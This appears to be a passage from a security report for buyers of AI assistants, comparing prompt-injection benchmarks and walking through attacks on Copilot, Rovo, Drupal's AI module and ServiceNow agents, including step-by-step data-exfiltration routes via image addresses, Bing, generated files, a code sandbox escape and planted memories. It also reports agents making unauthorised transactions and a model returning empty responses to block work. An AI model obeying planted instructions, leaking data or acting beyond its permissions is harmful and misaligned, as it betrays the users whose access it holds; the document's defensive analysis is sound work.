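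Newer versions are not always safer. Grok improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly worse on this test than Kimi K3, with more attacks succeeding. A firm could have received the weaker model simply because its vendor switched versions.

PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which normally means that each case had five attempts and counted as a successful attack if any of them worked. If PromptArmor averaged five runs instead, the same percentages would mean the models are more vulnerable, so a buyer should confirm which method it used. All the models ran at medium effort, which limits how much they reason, and a product may use a different setting. The ranking also doesn't report how well the models completed their tasks, so a model could rank well by refusing to finish the work.

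PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the results because its business is AI security, including the risks firms take on from AI vendors, and it gains customers when buyers worry about such attacks. The first advantage it advertises for FrontierBreach is a higher attack success rate than other benchmarks, and it calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. This gives PromptArmor good reason to keep the attacks that work and drop the rest. That would raise the rates for most models, so the order of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages. OpenAI has the opposite incentive when it tests its own models.

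### Why one model has several scores

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have scores from all three tests:

| Test | What the percentage measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-Red | Average success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, for OpenAI | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor, FrontierBreach | Success in test cases, k=5 | 33.3% | 7.6% |

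The 15 attempts allowed to Gray Swan's attacker explain less than half of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If each attempt succeeds 0.21% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 15 is at most 15 × 0.21%, or 3.15%. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attempts must have succeeded at an average rate of at least about 0.57% (8.5% ÷ 15), nearly three times OpenAI's figure for GPT-Red. Safeguards can't explain the difference, because they were on in Gray Swan's test and should have lowered its rate.

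The remaining difference comes from the attacks and the tasks, though the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Contestants wrote Gray Swan's attacks to beat other agents, and Astra had not trained against them as it had against GPT-Red. The tasks also included operating a computer, which Opus 4.6 had handled much worse than coding.

A buyer can't use a fixed factor to convert between OpenAI's and Gray Swan's scores, because Gray Swan's figure is about 40 times OpenAI's for Astra but only about 7 times for Sol. Astra was much harder to attack than Sol in all three tests, but the improvement was 18-fold in OpenAI's test, threefold in Gray Swan's and a little over fourfold in PromptArmor's. The two outside tests are a better guide for deciding whether an upgrade is worthwhile.

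The two outside scores for Astra, 8.5% and 7.6%, are similar partly by coincidence, since the tests used different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts. None of the three scores measures a firm's chance of suffering a breach, a point TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes about OpenAI's figures. That chance also depends on how many hostile messages arrive and what the tool can reach.

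### From a model to a product

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that any result for an agent applies to a specific combination of the model, the software around it, the environment the agent acts in, and the person or organisation that gives the agent authority. The software includes the instructions, memory, tool descriptions, retry rules and password handling. Changing any of these can change the result even if the model stays the same.

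OpenAI's card gives an example, although it concerns agents that overstep without an attacker. The tasks used realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%, which fell to 7.4% when OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. For Astra, the same policy lowered unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but barely changed data leaks, which were 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. OpenAI's own users get this policy by default. An application vendor that writes its own instructions for the model may leave it out, and its product would then behave differently from the one OpenAI measured.

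The ways data can leave a product matter as much as its instructions. Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks* examines Google's Gemini assistant as a product. Google has blocked data theft through image addresses, but an attacker can still put the data in a link that the user need only click. Google has acknowledged that this version remains unfixed. Low attack rates for Gemini 4 models indicate how rarely an injection might get that far, but they don't measure the risk from the link itself.

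A model with a high attack rate can also pose little risk if its access is limited. Grok 4.5 had the worst rate in FrontierBreach, but if a firm used it only to summarise public reports, with no connectors and no way to load images or links, a successful injection could do little more than spoil a summary. The mail assistant from the first section can open every contract in the firm, so it would be riskier even with a model that had a much lower attack rate.

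### What a usable score has to state

A score is only useful to a buyer who can tell what it covers. It needs to state at least six things, shown here with an invented result for the mail assistant:

| What the score states | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, tested 2–6 November 2026 |
| Surrounding software | Version 3.1 of the assistant, with the vendor's standard instructions and its injection filter on |
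| Permissions | Reads one mailbox and the contracts folder; sends mail without approval |
| Attempt budget | Ten attack goals, up to 100 attempts each, revised after every failure; two goals reached |
| Utility | 36 of 40 tasks completed without an attack, 240 of 300 with one |
| Boundary tested | From email bodies and attachments to the arrival of data on an outside server; calendar, memory and links not tested |

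The boundary is the part of the system that the test covered, from where the hostile text went in to where the tester looked for harm. A test of the model alone can show that the model wrote a request to send a contract, but it takes a test of the whole product to show whether the product blocked the request or the contract got out. In the example, the result doesn't show what a hostile calendar invitation would do, because nobody tried one.

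Vendors often don't report how well a model completes its tasks, and two models with the same safety score can behave very differently. The security vendor Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what was suspicious and declined. An empty response counts as safe because it leaks nothing. In a mail assistant, however, anyone who knows an employee's address could stop the morning summary from appearing by emailing an attack. Reco's figures come from attacks, so they don't show how often Fable 5 would return nothing for harmless mail. To find that out, a buyer needs the number of tasks completed with no attack present.

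### Questions for the vendor

A vendor with a serious testing programme should be able to answer most of these questions from its records:

1. Which versions of the product and the model did you test, with which settings, and what have you changed since? If the vendor can give only the model provider's score, nobody may have tested the product.
2. Who wrote the attacks, and did you use the same attacks, or the same automated attacker, to train the model or adjust the filter?
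3. Did the testers revise their attacks after each failure? What share of the attack goals had they reached after 1, 10 and 100 attempts?
4. How many different scenarios and techniques lie behind the percentage? A rate based on 10,000 attempts may rest on 14 scenarios.
5. What happens to the rate if you switch off your safeguards? A large rise means that the product relies on them, and the firm should then ask how it would notice if one failed.
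6. Which of the places where outside text can enter, and which of the routes by which data can leave, did you not test?
7. Did the test account have the permissions that our staff will have? If it had fewer, what could a successful attack do with ours?
8. How many ordinary tasks did the product complete in the same configuration, and how often did it return nothing or stop to ask for help? Did any of the tasks require it to act on what it read?
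9. Who paid for the test, and did the testers have the right to publish a bad result?
10. After your most recent fix, did you repeat only the reported attack, or did you also try new versions of it?
11. May we see the successful attacks under a confidentiality agreement, and run our own on a test account? A vendor may have good reasons to keep the attack texts private, but it can still describe which goals the testers reached and by which route.

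## Repeated repairs to Microsoft Copilot, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business edition of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, answers questions using an employee's mail, calendar and company files, and can open anything the employee can open. Copilot Personal runs on a private account, which users can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive.

Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published five named attacks on Copilot: EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. In each, text from an outsider caused Copilot to collect private data and send it to the attacker. Microsoft fixed all five on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

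Two research teams found all five. Aim Labs, part of the start-up Aim Security, found EchoLeak. Cato Networks bought the start-up in September 2025, and the team found ReLeak under its new name, Cato AI Labs. Varonis, a data security company, found the other three. Cato and Varonis both sell protection against this kind of theft, so they gain customers when a report causes alarm. Microsoft's fixes confirm that the flaws were real, but the finders' descriptions of how serious they were need more caution.

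This list is incomplete. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes data theft and lasting memory attacks that an independent researcher reported in 2025 and Microsoft has since patched, and Microsoft has published at least one other advisory of the same kind. Copilot's record also can't show how often other assistants fail, because Copilot attracts many researchers and Microsoft publishes CVE records even for flaws it has already repaired on its servers. A vendor with no such records may not publish them.

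### Ways in and ways out

ReLeak consists of three attacks that share a way in, so the table lists them separately.

| Attack | Edition | How the instruction arrived | How the data left | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Business | Email | Image address, loaded through a trusted Microsoft service | Ask Copilot an ordinary question |
| Reprompt | Personal | Link with a question filled in | Web requests made by Copilot | Click the link |
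| SearchLeak | Business | Link with a search filled in | Image address, passed on by Bing | Click the link |
| CoSnitch | Personal | Link with a question filled in | Web request made by Copilot | Click the link |
| ReLeak, image route | Business | Email | Image address, passed on by Bing | Ask Copilot an ordinary question |
| ReLeak, file route | Business | Email | Link inside a file that Copilot created | Ask Copilot an ordinary question |
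| ReLeak, code route | Business | Email | Web request made by code that Copilot ran | Ask Copilot an ordinary question |

EchoLeak closely resembles the newsletter attack in the first section. The attacker sent an email, which Copilot later retrieved while looking for material to answer a question. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls the weakness an "LLM scope violation". SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) explains the term as getting a model to leak information from beyond its intended context.

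Security companies call such attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The victim does have to use Copilot, which employees with a licence do every day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that EchoLeak didn't rely on any specific user behaviour, so training staff to be careful with links would not have helped.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, the highest in the series. A post on Norton's user forum, *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, repeats press reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025. Microsoft's advisory of 11 June, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), described it as fully mitigated and not exploited.

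### Links that carry a question

Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch all used the trick described in the first section, a link that opens an assistant with a question already filled in. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that block suspicious sites let it through.

*Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes the attack on the personal edition of Copilot. Copilot had safeguards against leaking data, but the attacker could get around them by having Copilot do the same thing twice. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

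The same way in still worked on the business edition's search page. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) says its researchers were surprised by this, because they had expected the business edition to have stricter safeguards. Getting the data out was harder than getting the instruction in, and the attack had to pass two protections:

1. The link told Copilot to search the user's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.
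2. Microsoft's software wraps Copilot's answers in a format that makes the browser show any image code as plain text. But it did so only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the wrapping took effect.
3. The page also had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's site wasn't on it, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was.
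4. Bing has a feature that searches by image. Given the address of a picture, it fetches the picture from there. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's site, using an address that contained the stolen text.

Varonis demonstrated the theft with the subject line of an email containing a security code. Such codes often stay valid for several minutes, long enough for an attacker to log in to another service.

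Programmers have known for years about safeguards that act too late and servers that fetch any address they receive. To exploit either mistake, an attacker would normally need a way to put image code into the victim's page, but here Copilot wrote that code for the attacker. Once an assistant writes part of a page, the vendor has to reassess any weakness it dismissed as harmless because no outsider could reach it.

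Reprompt affected a different edition of Microsoft Copilot from EchoLeak, and SearchLeak a different edition from Reprompt. The Next Web therefore overstates the evidence when it presents the three as a series in which each attack bypassed protections from the previous fix. Varonis showed that a route of attack Microsoft had dealt with in one edition remained open in another, so a customer who reads about a fix should ask which other products accept the same kind of input.

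Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says the company reported the CoSnitch attack in December 2025, a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt. Both attacks began with a link to the personal edition of Copilot, but the January patch did not stop CoSnitch, which Microsoft fixed only on 18 August 2026.

Varonis found CoSnitch in an unusual way, by questioning Copilot itself. An ordinary link only filled in the question, and the user still had to press Enter. The researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't also send the question. Copilot gave technical reasons with each refusal, and one refusal named an undocumented setting that Copilot described as disabled. When the researchers added the setting to a link, the question ran as soon as the page opened, and it kept running even if the user closed the page immediately. A tester can use the same approach with little effort, as long as they test every claim,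 because a model can also invent settings.

Copilot could then search the connected Gmail account, encode the results and put them into the address of a web page that it was told to summarise. Fetching the page delivered the data. The encoding hid passwords from filters that look for them, and the request looked like any other Copilot request for a web page.

One part of CoSnitch needed no special link. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, hidden text on the page could store a lasting instruction in Copilot's memory, while the user saw a normal summary. In one test, the stored instruction made Copilot tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk.

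Varonis places the CoSnitch flaw in the personal edition of Copilot, and Microsoft lists only the web version as affected. The risk to a firm is therefore narrower than Varonis suggests when it says CoSnitch steals data "from enterprises". It comes mainly from employees who use personal Copilot accounts for work or connect them to mailboxes that contain work messages. A firm that has bought only the business edition may still have such employees.

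Microsoft's advisory credits three people with finding CoSnitch: one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no stated employer. It doesn't include the dates when each of them found it, but if three people could find the flaw, an attacker might have found it too.

### Three ratings for one flaw

Published ratings for SearchLeak range from medium to the maximum possible:

| Source | Rating |
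|---|---|
| Varonis | Critical |
| Microsoft | Critical, with a CVSS score of 6.5 |
| US National Vulnerability Database | CVSS score of 7.5 |
| TechRadar | "10/10 critical" |

Microsoft rates flaws both in words, from low to critical, and by CVSS score. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak "Critical" and gives it a CVSS score of 6.5. Varonis correctly reported "Critical" as Microsoft's highest severity rating. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*, TechRadar then apparently assumed that this meant the highest CVSS score, 10, but no official record gives SearchLeak that score. TechRadar's headline also urged readers to "patch now", although there was nothing for them to patch.

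The difference between 6.5 and 7.5 comes from a single question, as Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports. Microsoft counted the victim's click as a required user action, and the national database assumed that the attack needed none. For a flaw like this one, the CVSS base score is the sum of an impact score and an exploitability score, rounded up to one decimal place:

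```
Microsoft, user action needed:     3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430  →  6.5
National database, none needed:    3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482  →  7.5
```

Microsoft is right about this, because the attack works only if the victim follows the link. CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a log of changes to the record, dates the national database's analysis to 8 June, a week before Varonis published the details. The Next Web says the national database also gave a score of 6.5, but The Next Web may have read Microsoft's score, which the database had received with the record.

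However, a score of 6.5 can understate the risk to a firm. If the firm gives confidentiality a high weight in the CVSS environmental metrics, SearchLeak's impact subscore rises from 3.595 to 5.393 and its total score rises to 8.3, even with the click counted.

Comparing flaws by their base scores can mislead too. Microsoft gave CoSnitch 8.8, although it affects the personal edition and also needs a click. It scored higher than SearchLeak, which got 6.5, only because Microsoft judged that CoSnitch could also seriously damage the accuracy and availability of data. A company that patched in order of score would have put a flaw in a consumer product ahead of one that exposed its own contracts.

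Automated labels also need checking before a firm uses them to decide what is urgent. CVEFeed marks SearchLeak as having a public exploit on GitHub, but the page it lists is an archive of technology newsletters.

### ReLeak

*ReLeak*, which Simonovich (2026) published for Cato on 3 December 2026, describes three new attacks on Copilot's business edition. An attacker needed only to get an email containing instructions into an employee's mailbox. Copilot followed the instructions when the employee asked a question that led it to retrieve the email.

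The image route was similar to the one in SearchLeak, but it didn't require a click. Copilot put confidential text into an image address, the employee's browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the text to the attacker's server.

In the file route, the email got Copilot to create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with the data in its address. Copilot saved the document in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage and sharing services. Microsoft's background software then processed it and followed the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.

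The code route used Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs small programs to answer questions. These programs run in a closed environment called a sandbox, and Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic goes in or out. The researchers broke this isolation and had a program send the data to an outside server. Customers can also add the code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's tools, but nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

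Antipov notes that the code flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. For a flaw that exposes data beyond the faulty component, the formula gives 7.4 if the user has to act and 8.6 if not. The reviewers therefore probably reconsidered whether the user has to act, the same point on which Microsoft and the national database disagreed over SearchLeak. The higher score is a better fit for an email that nobody has to open.

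Cato's researchers used AI agents to find these flaws. The agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts, much like the automated searches described in the section on adaptive attackers.

In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. The case for this is strong with regard to how attacks reach Copilot, because an unread email could still direct it and Microsoft's filter against injected instructions stopped none of the three attacks.

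There are also some signs of progress. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot didn't follow blunt commands in the email, so the researchers had to make their instructions look like legitimate requests. Microsoft fixed the code flaw within 50 days, compared with about four months for EchoLeak. The number of attempts each attack took in 2025 and in 2026 would settle whether Copilot's defences have improved, because a defence that raises the number from ten to a thousand is better even if the attacker eventually succeeds. Press accounts of ReLeak don't give this number. Cato sells AI security, so it has a reason to describe Microsoft's protection as inadequate.

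### What the repairs changed

Microsoft describes its protection against indirect injection as layered. Some layers make hostile instructions less likely to work or detect them on the way in, and others limit the damage if an instruction gets through. The attacks got past layers of both kinds:

- The filter on the way in, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection protection, let through instructions that looked like ordinary work.
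- The wrapping of answers worked as designed, but after the browser had already sent its request.
- The content security policy blocked unknown sites but trusted Bing, which would contact any site on request.
- The sandbox around the code interpreter had a hole in it.

Only the filter depends on recognising hostile language. The other three layers are ordinary code, the kind of protection found more dependable than detectors in earlier sections. They failed because of mistakes that programmers can correct, for example by wrapping the answer before the browser displays it. This is a reason to expect repairs to these layers to help more than another round of filter updates. But each repair blocks only one route by which data can leave, and new features add more routes. Copilot's ability to create files and run code gave ReLeak two of its three routes.

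In its advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch, Microsoft states that the flaw has "already been fully mitigated" and that users don't need to do anything, but it doesn't explain what it changed. According to Faisal, Microsoft fixed ReLeak's code flaw on 17 September, its file flaw on 11 November and its image flaw on 15 November. Microsoft very probably blocked the three routes for taking data out one at a time, because a fix that stopped Copilot from following instructions in emails would have closed them all on the same day. For almost eight weeks after the first fix, an attacker who could no longer use the code interpreter could still have used a file or an image.

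The Bing route is more worrying. Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated on 4 June 2026. Cato sent its reports of a new flaw between 29 July and 20 August, so data could still leave through Bing at least 55 days after that declaration. Microsoft didn't fix the new flaw until November. Antipov calls the two channels similar but not identical. Microsoft may have repaired the search page or the late wrapping in June and left Bing alone, or it may have closed one Bing address and missed another. In either case, a customer who repeated Varonis's original attack in July would have seen it fail and might have concluded that data could no longer leave through Bing.

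In every case, Copilot followed instructions in text that the user hadn't written, using the user's own permissions. The repairs blocked particular links, images, files and network connections. None is known to have removed this behavior, and the arguments in the second section give little reason to think that a patch could.

### What a customer could know before the fix

Varonis and Cato followed coordinated disclosure, so customers heard about each flaw only after Microsoft had dealt with it. The table shows how long this took.

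| Flaw | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Details published | Time from report to fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About 4 months | None, according to Microsoft |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | About 5 months | None known |
| SearchLeak | Date not published | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Unknown | None, according to Microsoft |
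| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months | None, according to Microsoft and Varonis |
| ReLeak, code route | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 28 to 50 days | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, file route | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 83 to 105 days | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, image route | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 87 to 109 days | None known to Cato |

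OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved SearchLeak's identifier on 30 April. Companies often reserve identifiers in batches, so this date doesn't establish when Varonis reported the vulnerability.

These periods overlap because Varonis reported CoSnitch before Microsoft had fixed Reprompt, and Cato sent the first ReLeak report before Microsoft had fixed CoSnitch. From August 2025 to 15 November 2026, Microsoft therefore always knew of at least one of these reported flaws that it had not completely fixed in one edition or the other. Throughout that time, a customer who looked up Copilot's published flaws would have found only repaired ones. The absence of published open flaws reflects how a vendor discloses them and is almost no evidence that the vendor knows of none.

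There was a good reason for the secrecy. If Varonis had described CoSnitch in December 2025, anyone could have used it for the next eight months, and customers couldn't have repaired Microsoft's servers themselves. Because of the secrecy, though, customers couldn't decide whether to keep using the affected feature in the meantime.

The statements about exploitation deserve only partial trust. Microsoft runs the servers, so it can search logs that customers and outside researchers can't. But in its advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch, it writes only "No" beside "Exploited" and doesn't say what it searched or how far back. Varonis says it has seen no evidence of anyone using CoSnitch, but that means little if, as Varonis also says, CoSnitch leaves no unusual signs. For ReLeak, Faisal's subheading attributes to Microsoft the claim that no customers were affected, but the article attributes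 it to Cato, which says only that it knows of none. Antipov and Punto Informatico report nothing stronger.

A firm's own monitoring would have caught little. In SearchLeak and ReLeak's image route, the employee's computer contacted Bing, which looks normal in a network log, and Bing then contacted the attacker. In the file route, Microsoft's servers made the request after the conversation ended, so the request did not pass through the firm's network. Varonis gives good advice in recommending that firms watch for links to Copilot's search page that contain long encoded text, but a firm could hardly have known to look for them before June 2026.

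Even without knowing the particular flaw, the firm could still limit what a successful attack would reach. After EchoLeak became public in June 2025, any customer had reason to assume that an email could sometimes direct Copilot. SearchLeak and ReLeak could take only what the employee's account could open, so narrower permissions would have limited the theft. Connecting fewer outside services likewise limits what CoSnitch can reach. Neither measure protects the employee's own mailbox, which Copilot has to read to be useful.

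Testing before rollout might also have found some of these routes, if the tester had listed every feature that produces output. A tester who planted an email and checked only for images in the answer would have missed the routes that used files and code. One who reset the test copy as soon as Copilot answered would also have missed the file route, because the data left up to eight minutes later. It is safer to leave the copy running for at least 15 minutes and then search the test server's logs. When Microsoft adds a feature that can write a file, run a program or load a page, the firm should add it to the list and test it before staff use it.

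The CoSnitch attack could continue after Microsoft repaired the flaw, because someone may already have planted notes in a user's Copilot memory. Microsoft's advisory says customers don't need to do anything to resolve the flaw, which is true of the software but doesn't cover these notes. According to Varonis, a planted note stays until the user deletes it, even if the user changes passwords or devices. Sri Lanka CERT's government advisory, *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, tells users to check Copilot's stored memories from time to time and remove any that look suspicious.

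## How other vendors have answered reports of prompt injection

Microsoft repaired all five named Copilot flaws on its own servers, so its customers had nothing to install. Other vendors have answered similar reports differently, and the answer largely decides what work the customer is left with. The cases here involve four products:

- Rovo is the AI assistant of Atlassian, which sells the project tracker Jira and the company wiki Confluence.
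- Drupal is free software for building websites, and its AI module adds chatbots and other language-model features.
- Now Assist is a set of AI agents from ServiceNow, whose software handles internal requests such as IT support tickets.
- Grok is xAI's chatbot.

| Case | Vendor's answer | CVE | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovo, through a link | Fixed on Atlassian's servers, 8 July 2026 | None | Nothing |
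| Rovo, through a file | A case number, then silence; still open on 5 August 2026 | None | Limit what Rovo can reach |
| Drupal AI module | New versions, 2 September 2026 | CVE-2026-84911 | Install the update |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | "Works as intended"; clearer documentation, 2025 | None named | Change the settings |
| Grok | Acknowledged; still open on 19 August 2026 | None | Limit what they use Grok for |

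### Rovo: one route fixed, another open

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's question already filled in, much like the links Varonis had used against Copilot. Rovo ran the question without a warning. It could search Jira, Confluence and any connected service, such as Slack or Microsoft 365, with the permissions of the person who clicked. One of Rovo's agents, built for web research, could then send the results to an outside site.

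*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* contains loacker's original bug report, which Atlassian received on 4 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service companies use to pay outsiders for finding flaws. The demonstration stole a private API key, a kind of password for software, from a Confluence page. Atlassian took 63 days to assess the report, paid $6,000 for it, and took another 183 days to fix the flaw.

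Varonis published its first attack of this kind on Copilot in January 2026, while Rovo was still vulnerable. For about six months, anyone who read about the Copilot attack could have tried the same idea on Rovo. Keeping the Rovo report secret therefore protected customers less than if the technique had been new.

According to loacker, the crafted links no longer insert and run an attacker's question. On 5 August, four weeks after that fix, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described a different attack. A user uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo gathers tickets and Confluence pages, adds their contents to a web address and opens it. If the user returns to the chat later, it shows only the suggested ticket changes.

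PromptArmor calls this attack "zero-click", although The Hacker News (2026) notes that the victim has to give Rovo the poisoned content. The content can be an uploaded file, but PromptArmor says a support ticket written by an outsider would also work, and many firms use Jira to collect such tickets.

The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. This stopped Rovo from searching the web, but Rovo still had the tool that opens web pages. An administrator could easily have assumed that the setting blocked outside connections. Repeating the test with web search off would reveal this kind of gap.

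PromptArmor reported the attack route to Atlassian on 23 May, received a case number two days later and got no answer to two further messages. The Hacker News could not establish whether Atlassian closed the route after 5 August, and no one has independently confirmed PromptArmor's result.

Customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo, as Varonis warns and Mascellino (2026) repeats in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, but they can limit its use. Atlassian turns Rovo on by default in its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, and administrators can then block its features in each supported app. Newer access controls in the Enterprise plan can also restrict it to certain groups of users. On sites that run several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat remain available until the administrator has blocked Rovo in every one of them. A firm that has decided against Rovo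 should log in with an ordinary employee's account to check that it is gone.

Varonis recommends that firms that keep using Rovo disconnect unused services, block its access to legal, HR and finance material, and disable the browsing agents if nobody needs them. These steps take little effort and limit the damage from attacks through either a file or the link.

### Drupal: repairs that each site has to install

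Drupal runs on servers that its users control, so its developers can publish a repair but can't apply it.

Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), an advisory dated 2 September, covers a flaw in the AI module's chatbot. An attacker who could plant instructions in a site's content could get the chatbot to include code in its answer, and that code then ran in the reader's browser. This is cross-site scripting, a web flaw much older than language models. The code can do whatever the reader's login allows, so an administrator is the most valuable target. Drupal rated the risk only 10 out of 25 because the attack was complex, required broad permissions and worked only on unusual configurations.

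Drupal (2026) had fixed a similar flaw on 8 July in a separate add-on that analyses how well a page suits search engines. An attack on it would have run as follows:

1. An outsider puts instructions for a language model into a comment on the page.
2. An editor requests an analysis, and the add-on sends the page and its comments to the model.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes code into its report, which the add-on stores.
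4. A user with high privileges opens the report, and the code runs.

The add-on had skipped the filters Drupal provides for text before display. Once the report passes through working filters, the model may still obey the comment, but the code does nothing.

Such filters have to cover every place where the software displays a model's output, and the AI module's developers have had to return to the problem several times. Drupal (2025) described one such flaw on 3 December 2025, in which hostile text from a site's users could reach the reader's browser through the model's answer. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), which has the same title as September's advisory, followed on 24 June and covered previews of model-generated text. On 28 October, the module received eight more advisories, according to Digital Matters' *Drupal AI Module Advisories* (2026). Five concerned cross-site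 scripting, and another concerned links that could send information to outside sites.

The most serious of the eight was a flaw in the code meant to remove dangerous links. Attackers could exploit it without logging in, and it affected default set-ups, so it deserved a much quicker response than September's.

Sites also had to keep moving to newer branches of the module:

| Advisory | Versions with the fix | Oldest branch repaired |
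|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | 1.0.7, 1.1.7, 1.2.4 | 1.0 |
| 24 June 2026 | 1.2.17, 1.3.8, 1.4.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 September 2026 | 1.3.13, 1.4.8 | 1.3 |
| 28 October 2026 | 1.4.11, 1.5.2 | 1.4 |

A firm that installed version 1.3.13 in September had followed the advisory, but eight weeks later it was running a branch with eight published flaws and no patches for them. Moving to a new branch usually takes more testing than a small update, so a firm should ask how long the developers will support a branch before building on it. Digital Matters reports that 27,603 sites use the module, but there is no figure for how many have installed the October versions.

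Attackers can learn from a Drupal advisory what to look for on sites that haven't updated, and because the code is open, they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The firm therefore needs somebody responsible for updating every site quickly. When Atlassian describes a flaw that it has already fixed on its servers, attackers can't use the description against Rovo.

### ServiceNow: a flaw or a setting?

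Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, found that an ordinary ServiceNow user could get an administrator's AI agents to reveal confidential records. The user in the demonstration could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's:

1. The user wrote instructions for AI agents in the description of a new ticket.
2. An administrator asked an agent that sorts tickets to process it.
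3. The sorting agent couldn't carry out the instructions alone, so ServiceNow's software found it another agent, one that could read and change records.
4. This second agent worked with the administrator's permissions. It copied text from a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it.

Nothing left the company's system, so a tester who watched only for outside connections would have missed the theft. In other tests, Costello got agents to send records out by email and to make a malicious user an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

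TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* attributes the attack to malicious agents with low privileges. AppOmni says the agents were standard ones supplied by ServiceNow, and only the person who wrote the ticket was malicious. A firm that responded by looking for malicious agents would therefore find none.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow then updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The update did not change customers' systems, so a firm that had already set up its agents stayed exposed until an administrator read the new text and acted on it.

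ServiceNow has a reasonable case for leaving the matter to its customers. Agents that pass work to each other are a feature customers may want, and the danger depends on who can write tickets, which ServiceNow can't know. Costello accepts that the attack works only if the agents' tools run without supervision, and customers can require a person to approve each action. Not every default was unsafe, either:

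| Setting | Default, according to AppOmni | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the agents | Lets agents find each other | Keep, but separate the teams |
| Teams | Agents on the same channel share one | A separate team for each kind of task |
| Whether other agents can find an agent | Yes, once published | No, for agents with powerful tools |
| Override that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised | Off | Leave off |

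Costello answers that the first three settings are "easy to overlook". Administrators often don't realise that ServiceNow has put their agents in the same team, and customers can hardly be said to have chosen a setting they never saw. This argument is convincing for the grouping and for the ability to find other agents, but less so for unsupervised tools, because AppOmni doesn't list them among the defaults and whoever set up the agents may have chosen that mode deliberately. ServiceNow and its customers therefore share the responsibility, but ServiceNow could have removed much of the risk for new customers by placing powerful agents in separate teams from the start.

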